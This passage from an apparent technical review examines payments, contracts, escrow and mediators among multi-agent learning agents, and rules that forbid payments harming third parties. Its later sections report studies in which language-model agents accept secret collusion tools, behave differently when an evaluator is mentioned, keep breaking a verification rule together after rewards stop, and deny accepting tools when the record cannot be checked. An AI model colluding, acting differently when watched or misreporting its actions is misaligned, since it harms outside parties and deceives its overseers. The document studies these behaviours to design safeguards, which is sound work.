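The self-interest level is the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. If each player keeps a share $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to the other, cooperating is better when $2(1-s) > s$, so each can keep just under two thirds.

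The share of rewards that agents must give away to make cooperation worthwhile can increase sharply with the size of the group. Suppose each of $n$ agents can put 1 into a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. Each contribution returns $2/n$ to every agent, including the contributor. If each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own rewards and exchanges the rest, contributing is worthwhile only if $s < 2/n$. Four agents could therefore keep almost half their rewards, but 100 agents could keep less than 2%. A cap that let agents give away at most 60% would allow cooperation among four agents but prevent it among 100.

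An earlier paper by the same group, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), also found that cooperation among many agents can require them to share almost all their rewards. But in some games the required share doesn't grow with the size of the group if the rules allow a suitable pattern of transfers. A designer therefore has to consider who can pay whom before deciding how much they can pay.

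For more complex games, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by experiment. They first trained seven agents without sharing, which tends to produce selfish behaviour, and then gradually increased the share of reward the agents exchanged. In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if agents leave some unpicked, the average collective reward was 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 when they kept 33%, and 540 when they kept 29%. A rule against giving away more than half of their rewards would probably have kept the collective reward well below its best level.

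Average results in Clean Up improved more gradually, from 3,646 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%. Willis and colleagues estimate that agents can keep between 29% and 33% in Commons Harvest, and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up. The averages come from only five runs per game, and starting from selfish behaviour makes cooperation harder to reach. Agents that began with skills they had learned alone also came to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their rewards, but they took longer.

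These figures don't translate directly into caps on payments for particular actions, because the agents shared a fixed proportion of all their rewards, whatever anyone did. Payment for a specific action can be much smaller. In Escape Room, for example, A needs to hand over only slightly more than 1 of the 10 it gains.

### Setting the size when rewards change

Some systems fix the size of each incentive instead of capping it. In MATE, an agent sends its neighbours a token, which is a fixed amount of reward, whenever a step turns out at least as well as the agent expected. A neighbour replies with a positive token if its own step, counting the token it received, also met its expectations. Otherwise it replies with a negative token, which is a penalty of the same size.

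*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2025) tested token values from 0 to 8 in the Coin Game. An agent in this game earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperation failed when tokens were too small or too large, and the range that worked narrowed as the number of agents increased. A token that is too large can therefore do harm, although a cap that is too high makes no difference if the payer chooses its payments well.

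A cap can act like a fixed token early in training. LIO multiplies a network output between 0 and 1 by the cap, and before training that output is typically near 0.5. Raising the cap from 2 to 100 would therefore raise the first payments from about 1 to about 50, far more than the reward of 10 for leaving by the door.

Unequal tokens also reduced cooperation. Two agents cooperated most when both used a token of 1 or both used 2, and less when one used 1 and the other 2. Larger differences reduced cooperation further, and an agent with a large token could have a strong, manipulative influence on one with a small token.

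To avoid this, each agent in MEDIATE adjusts its token as its expected return changes, and the agents then agree on the average. They exchange the values in pieces so that no agent has to reveal its own. The table gives the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour, averaged over eight runs. The two MEDIATE figures are for variants that differ in whether each agent starts its next adjustment from the agreed token.

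| Method | Two agents, smaller rewards | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 50% | 16% |
| Fixed token of 1 | 69% | 39% |
| Adjusted tokens without agreement | 86% | 18% |
| MEDIATE, agreed token adopted | 93% | 50% |
| MEDIATE, agreed token not adopted | 97% | 41% |

Agreement made the biggest difference with six agents, although those results varied widely between runs. In a harvesting game, MEDIATE did only slightly better than agents without incentives. Averaging also lets an agent manipulate the result. In a group of six, an agent that overstates its token by 6 raises everyone's token by 1, and the private exchange hides which agent did it. Taking the median instead would make this harder.

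Fixed sizes cause further trouble when the scale of rewards changes. In their 2026 study of changing rewards, Altmann and colleagues derive the smallest MATE token that secures cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma:

$$x \ge \max\left\{P-S,\; \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}.$$

Here $R$ is the payoff when both players cooperate and $P$ the payoff when both defect. A lone defector gets $T$, and the player it exploits gets $S$. With Yang and colleagues' payoffs, the token must be at least 1, and multiplying every payoff by ten raises this minimum to 10.

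A fixed cap also becomes unsuitable in the same way when the scale of rewards changes. If all rewards in Escape Room increase tenfold, the useful range becomes 10 to 100, so a cap of 2 ends cooperation. If they shrink to a tenth, the range becomes 0.1 to 1, and the cap allows a fine twenty times as large as B's opportunity cost.

Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training in several games, using a steady increase, a gradual decay, sudden steps and a fading oscillation. MATE with a fixed token of 1 sustained cooperation in only one test, the steady increase in a twelve-agent harvesting game. In some of the other tests, agents using MATE cooperated less than agents without incentives. In the scheme that Altmann and colleagues propose, agents exchange differences in reward, so the incentives grow and shrink with the rewards. Cooperation under this scheme held up through the increase,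 decay and steps, and dipped briefly during the oscillation, when rewards came close to zero.

These tests rescaled every agent's rewards together. If only one agent's rewards rose, the scheme could transfer much of the increase to that agent's neighbours, even if the agent had done nothing to exploit them.

A cap set at a multiple of the recipient's opportunity cost can adapt to each agent, provided the designer re-estimates that cost as rewards change. But a payer could lower the estimate, and with it the cap, by blocking B's way to the orchard. The designer therefore has to estimate the cost with blocking disabled, as for the baseline.

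## Requiring consent, escrow or a mediator

A cap limits payments but gives recipients no say in them. A designer could instead let recipients refuse payments, hold each payment back until the recipient has earned it, or have a mediator approve and enforce agreements.

### A right to refuse

A right to refuse fines amounts to a ban on them, since agents would refuse them all. A right to refuse positive payments is less obviously useful, because an agent that turns one down gives up an immediate gain. Refusing helps only if accepting would teach the agent a habit that the payer could exploit later.

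Chelărescu tested a right to refuse payments by giving LIO agents an extra action that discards whatever the others send. The payer still loses a discarded payment, and this loss was meant to teach it to offer at least the recipient's opportunity cost. In the altered Escape Room, where the door gives a reward of 1.1, exploitation fell. But neither agent learned to offer the other a fair payment for pulling the lever, so both stayed at the start and earned 0.

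Chelărescu concludes that rejecting rewards usually makes cooperation fail, but the thesis tests the option to reject only in this game. Cooperation was worth so little here that only a very narrow range of payments left both agents better off. The option to reject might disrupt cooperation less in the original Escape Room, where that range is much wider.

Refusing would also have come too late for the recipient in Chelărescu's earlier run, which kept pulling the lever after its partner stopped paying. By then it had no payment to refuse. It would have had to refuse earlier, while the payments were still worth accepting, and an ordinary learner doesn't look that far ahead. Chelărescu suggests, but did not test, a rejection rule that predicts how accepting a payment will change the recipient's own policy, much as LIO's incentive function does for the payer.

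In MATE, the token scheme from the previous section, a rejection also penalises the sender. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, define agent $i$'s total reward as

$$\hat r_i = r_i + \max_j x_j + \min_j y_j ,$$

where $r_i$ comes from the environment, $x_j$ is a token that neighbour $j$ sends, and $y_j$ is $j$'s reply to a token from $i$. A neighbour that rejects a token still keeps it, so a rejection is really a complaint backed by a fine.

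How well this protects an agent depends on how much a token is worth. Suppose agent A takes a coin of B's colour in the Coin Game, which gives A 1 and costs B 2, and ignore what either agent expects from later steps. If tokens are worth 1, B is still at −1 after receiving A's token, so it rejects the token and A's gain falls to 0. If tokens are worth 2, B breaks even and accepts. A then receives 2 in reply and ends with 3, although the two agents together lost 1 in the game itself. Because the system creates tokens from nothing, A profits by buying B's consent. Phan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the four-agent Coin Game when tokens were worth more than 1. One agent often "bribed" the others to move away and then collected the coins alone.

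MATE with tokens of 1 gave the highest total reward of the methods Phan and colleagues ran in the Coin Game and in a twelve-agent harvesting game, averaged over 20 runs. With only six harvesters, it did about as well as LIO and selfish learning. When one agent in the four-agent Coin Game ignored rejections, cooperation fell, and it fell furthest when that agent left the scheme altogether. One rule-breaker made no difference in the twelve-agent game, where agents exchange tokens only with neighbours they can see. A rejection therefore restrains a sender only if the sender's learning algorithm counts the fine, and a designer who doesn't control every agent cannot ensure that.

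### Cancelling every payment at once

A right to refuse particular payments may not be enough to sustain cooperation, even among players who know all the payoffs. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets −1. Before playing, each player announces binding promises to pay and binding rules about which payments it will accept.

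Suppose the players plan to cooperate and get 2 each. To make this stable, player 1 must promise to pay player 2 at least 2 if player 1 defects alone, and player 2 must agree to accept that payment. But player 1 can do better by exploiting this agreement, promising only 1.5 for defecting alone and refusing everything player 2 offers. Defecting is then better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Player 1 ends with 2.5, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

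Yamada's remedy makes all payments depend on each other. Each player accepts payments only if everyone has promised exactly what they planned, and no payment takes effect unless everyone accepts. If player 1 changes its promise, all payments are cancelled and the players return to the original game, where player 1 gets 0. With any number of players, this rule can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get in some equilibrium of the original game.

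The rule works because the players commit to it in advance. Suppose they instead vote after seeing the promises, and a single vote cancels every payment. When player 1 promises 1.5, player 2 gets 0.5 if it lets the promise stand and 0 if it cancels, so it doesn't cancel. The vote keeps player 2 from falling below its baseline but doesn't restore cooperation. It would, however, let player 2 defend itself against the promise of 20 in Chicken. In Geffner and colleagues' staged protocol, by contrast, a vote to stop leaves earlier promises in force.

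Even Yamada's stricter rule offers limited protection if the original game has several equilibria. In the version of Chicken used earlier, player 2 gets 2 in one equilibrium and 0 in another. The rule can sustain an agreement in which player 1 swerves, player 2 goes straight, and player 2 hands over its whole payoff of 2. If player 2 refuses, the players switch to the equilibrium in which it also gets 0.

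These measures don't protect anyone whose consent isn't required. Suppose A pays C 1 unit to destroy 2 units of B's reward, and C loses nothing by doing so. C has no reason to refuse, and B can't reject the payment because it isn't offered to B. Yamada's rule would protect B if B were one of the players, because any player's refusal cancels all the payments. But giving every player a veto also lets any one of them block an agreement that would help the rest, and it doesn't protect people or agents who have no veto.

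### Holding payments in escrow

Escrow protects an agent from doing the work and then going unpaid, which a right to refuse doesn't do. A third party holds the money and releases it once the agent has met the condition.

The self-enforcing transfer equilibrium of Liu and colleagues relies on this kind of enforcement. Each player has a prescribed strategy and promises payments of zero or more to the others. A recipient collects only if it keeps to its own strategy. Let $U_i$ be player $i$'s payoff in the game when everyone complies, and let $p_{i\to j}$ be its payment to player $j$. The first condition is that nobody gains by deviating:

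$$\max_{a_i} U_i(a_i) \;\le\; U_i + \sum_{j\neq i} p_{j\to i} .$$

The left side is the most that player $i$ could get by choosing a different action while the others comply. The right side adds the payments that it would forfeit. The other condition limits what player $i$ pays to any group $S$ of recipients:

$$\sum_{j\in S} p_{i\to j} \;\le\; U_i - \min_{a_S} U_i(a_S) .$$

The right side is what player $i$ would lose if the group did the worst it could.

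In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, escrow can enforce the lopsided deal in which a defector buys the other player's cooperation for 0.2, but it can also support mutual cooperation. Each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps its payoff of 0.6. A player that defects instead raises its payoff from 0.6 to 1 but forfeits the 0.4 it was promised, so it gains nothing.

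In Liu and colleagues' simulations with 64 players, learners that used payments reached higher total payoffs than learners without them. The calculations add only about 5% to the running time with 256 players.

The limit on payments causes trouble when one agent can harm another. Suppose A and B each gather apples worth 5, and A can trample B's trees, which would reduce B's payoff by 3 without affecting A's. B doesn't need to pay A, since A has no reason to trample the trees. But the second condition allows B to pay up to 3 for A's restraint, and Liu and colleagues' learning rule sets the payment at 3. Each agent pays another the difference between its actual payoff and the worst payoff the other could have caused. B therefore pays A 3 to leave the trees alone and ends with 2. Escrow makes this arrangement more dependable, because A collects only if the trees survive.

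Liu and colleagues use the worst case because a payer may not know what the recipient wants, and so cannot predict how it would behave without payment. A designer who can estimate the recipient's opportunity cost could use that estimate instead. A gives up nothing by leaving the trees alone, so a cap at twice its opportunity cost would reduce B's payment to zero.

### Binding offers

Even with escrow, a player may gain by changing its payments and its action together. It might pay the others to keep to the plan while it deviates, or withdraw its payments and defect. Liu and colleagues describe a game in which this possibility rules out the best outcome, whatever payments the players promise.

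| Row player | Column player | Payoffs (row, column) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.4, 0.55 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.5, 0.5 |

The row player gains 0.4 by defecting alone, so the column player must pay it at least 0.4 for cooperating. But the column player can secure 0.5 by paying nothing and defecting, so it will give up at most 0.1 overall. The row player would therefore have to pay back at least 0.3. The row player won't pay more than 0.2, because that is all it would lose if the column player defected.

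A mediator can solve this by making each player a single binding offer that covers what to do and what to pay, which the player must accept or decline as a whole. The payments must sum to zero. In this game, the mediator can tell both players to cooperate and set all payments to zero. Each then gets 0.6, and neither can be sure of more than 0.5 by declining. Liu and colleagues prove that such offers can support the outcome with the highest total payoff in any finite game.

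Their proof assumes that a player who declines gets only the most it can secure when the others try to minimise its payoff. They call this a non-credible threat, because the others might not want to carry it out. In the orchard, B's fallback is then 2, although B would have 5 if A left it alone. The payments in the proof give each player its fallback plus an equal share of whatever remains. The total is 10 and the fallbacks are 5 for A and 2 for B, so they split the remaining 3 equally, and A ends with 6.5 and B with 3.5. B is 1.5 worse off than if A had left it alone, because it has paid A that amount not to trample B's trees, in a deal the mediator enforces.

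A designer can avoid this by setting each player's fallback to its return without the channel. In the orchard, both fallbacks are then 5, and nobody owes anything. The offers can still support any outcome whose total is at least the sum of the fallbacks, so the change need not reduce cooperation. But someone has to ensure that an agent that declines gets its fallback, which here means stopping A from trampling the trees.

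### Contracts that any agent can veto

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract and every other agent accepts or vetoes it. The contract specifies how much reward moves between agents for each combination of situation and actions, and can include a signing fee. If any agent vetoes the contract, the original game is unchanged. After signing, agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes the rewards they receive.

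In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues also used, one such contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 1.5. Both players then get −1.5, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. They accept the contract because they get −1 each under it and would get −2 each if either vetoed it. An agent that refuses to sign is no worse off than it would be without any channel for payments or penalties. Requiring consent can therefore allow penalties, such as this fine, that a general ban would exclude.

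A contract can also solve the problem that stopped nine agents from paying a tenth agent to clean the river. Suppose the contract charges each of the nine 0.15 and gives the cleaner 1.35. All ten gain from signing, because cleaning costs the cleaner 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of the nine. None of the nine can refuse to pay and still benefit, because a single veto would leave the river dirty.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes the proposal and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, the agents reach the highest total payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it wouldn't want to carry out. The proposer's own return is

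$$W^* - \sum_{j\neq i} V_j ,$$

where $W^*$ is the highest possible total and $V_j$ is what agent $j$ would get after a veto. Everyone except the proposer therefore ends exactly at its veto payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer can charge a signing fee of 1 and end with 0, while the other player gets the same −2 as without a contract. In Escape Room, if both agents would otherwise stand still, A gets all 9 if it makes the proposal, and B gets all 9 if it does. Neither case involves a threat, but the right to propose decides who receives the entire cooperation gain.

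Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't necessarily fix this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the total can then fall below its maximum, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the next one. They suggest that designers who want fairer results limit the size of transfers, though this may reduce the total.

The contracts were tested with groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs per setting. In Cleanup, an agent received up to 0.2 from the others for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent that took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby paid the other agents up to 10. A third environment simulated a road where an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars. The penalty for each step of delay was 100 for the ambulance but only 1 for a car, so the ambulance could gain by paying cars to let it pass.

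With an ordinary learning algorithm, contracts produced the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma for all three group sizes but did worse in the larger Cleanup groups. One likely reason is that proposers settled on poor contracts before the other agents had learned how to respond to better ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained agents first to play under randomly chosen contracts, and then to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex environments, this two-stage training did about as well as, or better than, training one controller to maximise the total reward. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the orchard was large enough for selfish learners to do best.

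These experiments are weaker evidence that consent protects individual agents. The reported results are totals, which could hide losses for some agents. In the second stage of training, the program also counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, so in a group of eight, five agents had no say in any given proposal.

The researchers wrote the contract conditions by hand and let agents choose only the amounts. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 did well with contracts they proposed themselves, but those models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that trained agents could find good conditions.

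### Learned mediators

A mediator can also act on agents' behalf without moving any reward between them. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) lets each agent either choose its own action or commit, which means letting the mediator choose for it. The mediator learns alongside the agents and can act differently depending on which agents have committed.

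In the prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues added a mediator that acted for any agent that committed to it, and that maximised the total reward of those agents. Both agents then committed about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated in about 98% of cases when both had committed but in about 1% when only one had, which protected that agent from exploitation by the other.

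The same mediator did worse with more players. Suppose each of three agents can contribute 1 to a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If all three commit to the mediator, each gains 1. If only two commit, the mediator still contributes for both, because each of them gains 1/3. The third agent then gets 4/3 without contributing, which is more than it would gain by committing, so it prefers to stay out.

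Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. On average, agents that commit must do at least as well as they would outside the group, and agents outside must do no better than they would by committing. Under these constraints, a mediator with two members should contribute only 75% of the time, which reduces the outsider's return to 1. The trained mediator contributed about 77% of the time. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

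| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

Longer commitments also helped. In a repeated version with three agents, the unconstrained mediator achieved 0.145 when agents could leave after every step and 0.963 when each commitment lasted ten steps. The constrained mediator achieved 0.478 and 0.986. But an agent that regrets a longer commitment has to wait longer to leave.

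These games are simple enough that the best joint policy is obvious, so the results show that the mediator can attract members but not that it can run a complicated environment. The constraints could also make a mediator coercive. For each member $i$ of the committed group $C$, the mediator learns to maximise

$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j r_j ,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are never negative and adjust during training to enforce the constraints. The last term lowers the mediator's score when outsiders do well. Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator does not punish outsiders in this way, and that members merely cooperate less when some agents stay out. That is true of the shared pot, where the worst a member can do is contribute nothing. In the orchard, a mediator that controlled A could meet both constraints by trampling the trees of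 any agent that refused to commit. Agents would then commit to avoid the damage.

The first constraint doesn't protect against this threat, because it compares joining with staying outside while the mediator still controls the other agents. To detect the threat, a designer has to compare agents' returns with those from training without a mediator. The designer could also prohibit the mediator from taking actions that hurt outsiders more than the members' ordinary selfish behaviour would.

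A mediator that can fine agents may come to rely on threats even if its only goal is to raise the total reward. The planner that Baumann and colleagues trained at first rewarded players for cooperating. Once the players usually cooperated, penalising the rare defection required less intervention than rewarding everyone else, so the planner stopped giving rewards.

### Checking compliance and trusting the enforcer

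Someone has to check whether agents have kept an agreement, and some conditions are easier to check than others. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract may in general need to depend on every agent's action. But if each departure from the plan leads to a recognisable situation, the contract can depend on situations alone. Their Cleanup contract pays agents for the waste they remove, so an agent that fires its cleaning beam and misses earns nothing. LIO's incentive function, by contrast, stopped distinguishing between removing waste and missing it late in training.

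Escrow is harder to use when an agent's prescribed strategy involves chance. If the agreement is to clean nine times out of ten, one missed turn does not prove a breach. The escrow holder would need a long record, and the agent would have to wait longer for its money. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator needs less monitoring of this kind, because it controls the agents that commit. But during training, it needs access to every agent's observations and rewards. If the agents have different owners, those owners might not want to reveal this information.

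Agents also have to trust whoever enforces the agreement. An escrow holder could keep the money, and a mediator could favour one side. Liu and colleagues' rule that payments sum to zero prevents a mediator from taking a cut. Without that rule, a mediator could charge B up to 3 for protection from A, even if A had never intended to trample the trees.

When deployed AI agents spend people's money, a payment system also has to establish what those people allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digital mandates that the user signs. A mandate can approve a particular purchase or set conditions, such as a price limit, under which the agent may buy without asking again. The signed mandate is evidence if the user later disputes a payment.

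A mandate controls when an agent may spend, but an agent with a valid mandate can still pay for something that never arrives. Escrow addresses this by controlling when the recipient may collect. Authorisation also does not show that a deal was fair. If one agent threatened to disrupt another's work unless it bought a worthless service, the payment could still satisfy the mandate as long as the price was within the limit.

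## Forbidding payments for harm to third parties

Consent and escrow protect the two sides of a deal, but not anyone outside it. If A pays 2 to the guard, B, to look away while A takes C's apples, worth 5, escrow only ensures that B gets paid. Payments can also harm an outsider in ways less obvious than theft, such as when bidders in an auction accept payments to bid less.

### Bidders who pay each other

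Kolumbus and colleagues apply their model of payments between learning agents to auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose bidder 1 values an item at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 8. If both bid these values, bidder 1 wins and pays 8.

Now suppose bidder 1's agent promises to pay 0.1 to bidder 2 whenever bidder 2 bids zero, and to pay 50 to bidder 2 whenever bidder 1 bids anything other than 10. The second promise makes 10 the best bid for bidder 1's agent, whatever bidder 2 does. Bidder 2 could then win only by paying 10 for an item worth 8 to it, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 0.1.

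| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, each bids its value | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| With the two promises | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

Bidder 1 no longer owes the promised 50 once its agent has learned to bid 10. But without that promise, any positive bid would win against a bid of zero, so the agent's bids could drift down until bidder 2 could profitably outbid it. As in Chicken, the payer gains by promising a large payment that it never has to make.

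The theorem covers any no-regret learners and any number of bidders, provided that the two highest values differ. Users do better by letting their agents pay, and the payment game has an approximate equilibrium in which the seller earns nothing after the learning phase. Other equilibria may exist, and the theorem does not show that users would find this one. The seller may also have less than 8 to lose, because no-regret learners in second-price auctions tend to bid below their values even without payments.

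In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, many common learners end up with bidder 1 winning at a price of about 8. If only bidder 1 makes payments, its most profitable policy is to pay bidder 2 an amount of 4, half of bidder 2's value, whenever bidder 2 bids zero. Bidder 1's average return then rises from 2 to 3.6, and bidder 2's rises from 0 to 4. Neither bids more than 4, so the seller loses over half its revenue. If the two bids are independent, the seller's revenue averages about 1.8.

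The total return does not change in the second-price auction. In the first-price auction, bidder 2 sometimes wins despite valuing the item less, but this lowers the total return by at most about 9%, whatever the two bidders' values are. Kolumbus and colleagues give a current example from blockchains, where trading bots make conditional payments to have their transactions executed first. Some of the price manipulation this allows would be illegal in traditional markets.

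### Contracts that make refusal worse

A payer can also profit from the harm that its contracts do to anyone who refuses to sign. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analyses one party, the proposer, that makes public offers to many agents. Let $x_i$ be what agent $i$ agrees to do, with 0 meaning that it refuses. Let $f(x)$ be the proposer's benefit and $u_i(x)$ agent $i$'s benefit, both before payments. The proposer has to leave each agent as well off as it would be if it alone refused, so it chooses the contracts that maximise

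$$f(x) + \sum_i u_i(x) - \sum_i u_i(0, x_{-i}).$$

The first two terms add up to the total return of everyone in the negotiation. The last term is what the agents could get by refusing. If that amount doesn't depend on what the others sign, the proposer does best by choosing the outcome with the highest total. But if each contract hurts those who refuse, it also lets the proposer pay the other agents less to sign. Segal proves that, under conditions that hold in most of the applications considered, the proposer then never contracts for less than the amount that is best for the group, and may contract for more. An agent that refuses can end up below the no-channel baseline, so the contracts can together amount to a threat even if each would be a harmless offer on its own.

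*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist with 100 customers and a potential rival that needs 15 of them to operate efficiently. If 86 customers promise to buy only from the monopolist, the rival stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign expects no rival to appear, and so loses nothing by signing. The monopolist can therefore buy the promises very cheaply, although all the customers would be better off with a second seller. In a reply to critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that excluding a rival this way is normally too expensive and is profitable only under limited conditions.

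*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) recreated the situation in a laboratory. When buyers could talk to each other, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, letting buyers talk made exclusion less likely. A designer could therefore let recipients communicate and require payers to offer them all the same terms.

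Votes can cost even less to buy. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) describes three neighbours voting on a developer's project that would harm each of them and needs two votes to pass. Suppose each neighbour would lose 5 from the project, and the developer promises 5.1 to any neighbour who votes yes if exactly one other neighbour also does.

| Other neighbours voting yes | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
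|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | −5 | −5 |

Voting yes is never worse and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer owes nothing. The neighbours lose a total of 15, and the payment log is empty.

This works because the payment depends on how the others vote. If it could depend only on the recipient's own vote, the developer would have to pay two neighbours more than 5 each to make yes their better choice however the others vote. A smaller payment could still succeed if each neighbour expected the other two to vote yes anyway. LIO's incentive function takes the actions of all the other agents as input, so it could represent the developer's cheaper contract. Restricting it to the recipient's own action would make such influence more expensive, but would also rule out useful contracts that depend on a whole group's actions.

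### Language models offered a chance to collude

A ban would matter less if recipients turned down harmful deals themselves. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested this with twelve language models. They offered each model either a secret channel for messages to one other player or secret strategic hints. In the baseline wording, they told the models that the tool was unfair to the rest of the players. A model could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

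Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of offers and the hints in 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel in 100% and the hints in 49%. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, accepted every neutrally worded offer of the channel when the prompt did not mention an outside evaluator. When the prompt did mention an evaluator, Claude Sonnet 5, another of the four, refused every such offer.

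Four small open-weight models then played with the tools. In a bluffing game, players with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In a text version of Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped adding to their scores. An index of equality, where 1 means equal rewards, fell from 0.94 without a tool to 0.67 with the channel.

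These games involved no transfers of reward, so they don't show how much a model would accept for harming someone. But they are strong evidence against relying on a recipient's scruples, because the same model could refuse or accept the same tool depending on how it was described. A learned incentive function provides no description, so the recipient learns only that an action earns reward.

Stopping the payments later may not undo the damage. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of language models check each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The message channel was too small to carry a complete log, but agents earned more reward by accepting the work anyway. Once both agents in a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved the history and continued it under different conditions. The experiment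 used 15 histories for each of three models.

Even after being told that the reward had stopped, the pairs broke the rule together in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. A penalty of 10 points for each violation had no significant effect. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour, but when only one agent was replaced, the other still accepted unverified work in most of its decisions. Enlarging the channel to fit complete logs also worked, and the agents then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A designer who finds a harmful payment should therefore check whether the recipient keeps doing the harm after the payment ends and, if so, reset or retrain the recipient.

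### A rule that a designer can test

The rule forbids a payment if the action it induces lowers any third party's expected return below the baseline by more than a set margin. For a third party $k$ and margin $m$, the designer forbids the payment if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_k^{\text{baseline}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_k^{\text{paid}}\big] > m .$$

Here $G_k^{\text{paid}}$ is $k$'s return when the recipient does what the payment induces. A natural baseline is $k$'s return after the designer removes the payer's incentives and lets all the agents learn again. The table uses a margin of 0.5.

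| Payment | Third party | Return at baseline | Return with payment | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays the guard B to look away | C, who owns the apples | 5 | 0 | No |
| A pays B to clean the river | Each other agent | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Bidder 1 pays bidder 2 to bid zero | Seller | 8 | 0 | No |
| The developer promises to pay for decisive votes | Each neighbour, through the others' votes | 0 | −5 | No |
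| A hires B to pick apples in a shared orchard | C, who also picks there | 5 | 3 | No |

The margin has to allow for noise. If the difference in C's return between paired runs has a standard deviation of 5, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.5, so the designer can't reliably distinguish a loss of 0.5 from none. But a wide margin lets small harms add up. With a margin of 0.5, a payment could lower the returns of nine agents by 0.4 each, or 3.6 in total. The designer can prevent this by also limiting the total loss.

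Someone has to estimate these losses, but the payer gains by understating them and the third party gains by overstating them. The designer also cannot rely on asking the recipient. Zeng and Rudzicz asked their four newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. Three of them sometimes denied it, and almost all the denials came when the questioner could not check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that condition, even when there was no penalty for admitting it.

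A designer with a simulator can measure the third party's return directly, which is safer than looking for suspicious behaviour by the agents. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that a seller can lose revenue even when each bidder's own bids look competitive. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each bid 4 half the time and 8 half the time. If they choose independently, the higher bid averages 7. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 6, although neither bidder's own pattern has changed. Bidding agents built on the same model can come to match each other's bids without any payment. A ban on payments would not prevent that, but it could stop one bidder from paying another to match its bids.

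When agents have different owners, the designer may not see the third party's rewards and would then have to use a learned estimate. Such estimates are least reliable in situations that rarely arose in training, which may include the harmful ones.

### Proxies and split payments

A payment can cause harm without being conditional on the harmful act. Instead of paying B to leave the gate, A could pay B to stand by the river whenever A is near the gate. A list of forbidden conditions would miss this. A rule based on C's return would catch it, because C loses the same 5 apples either way. Such proxy conditions can also arise by accident, since a learned incentive function responds to whatever tended to precede the payer's gains.

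Splitting a payment causes more trouble, because each part may look harmless when the designer tests it alone. The table compares three tests: adding one payment to a game without any, removing one payment from the full arrangement, and removing all payments.

| Arrangement | Loss caused by one payment alone | Loss prevented by removing one | Loss prevented by removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
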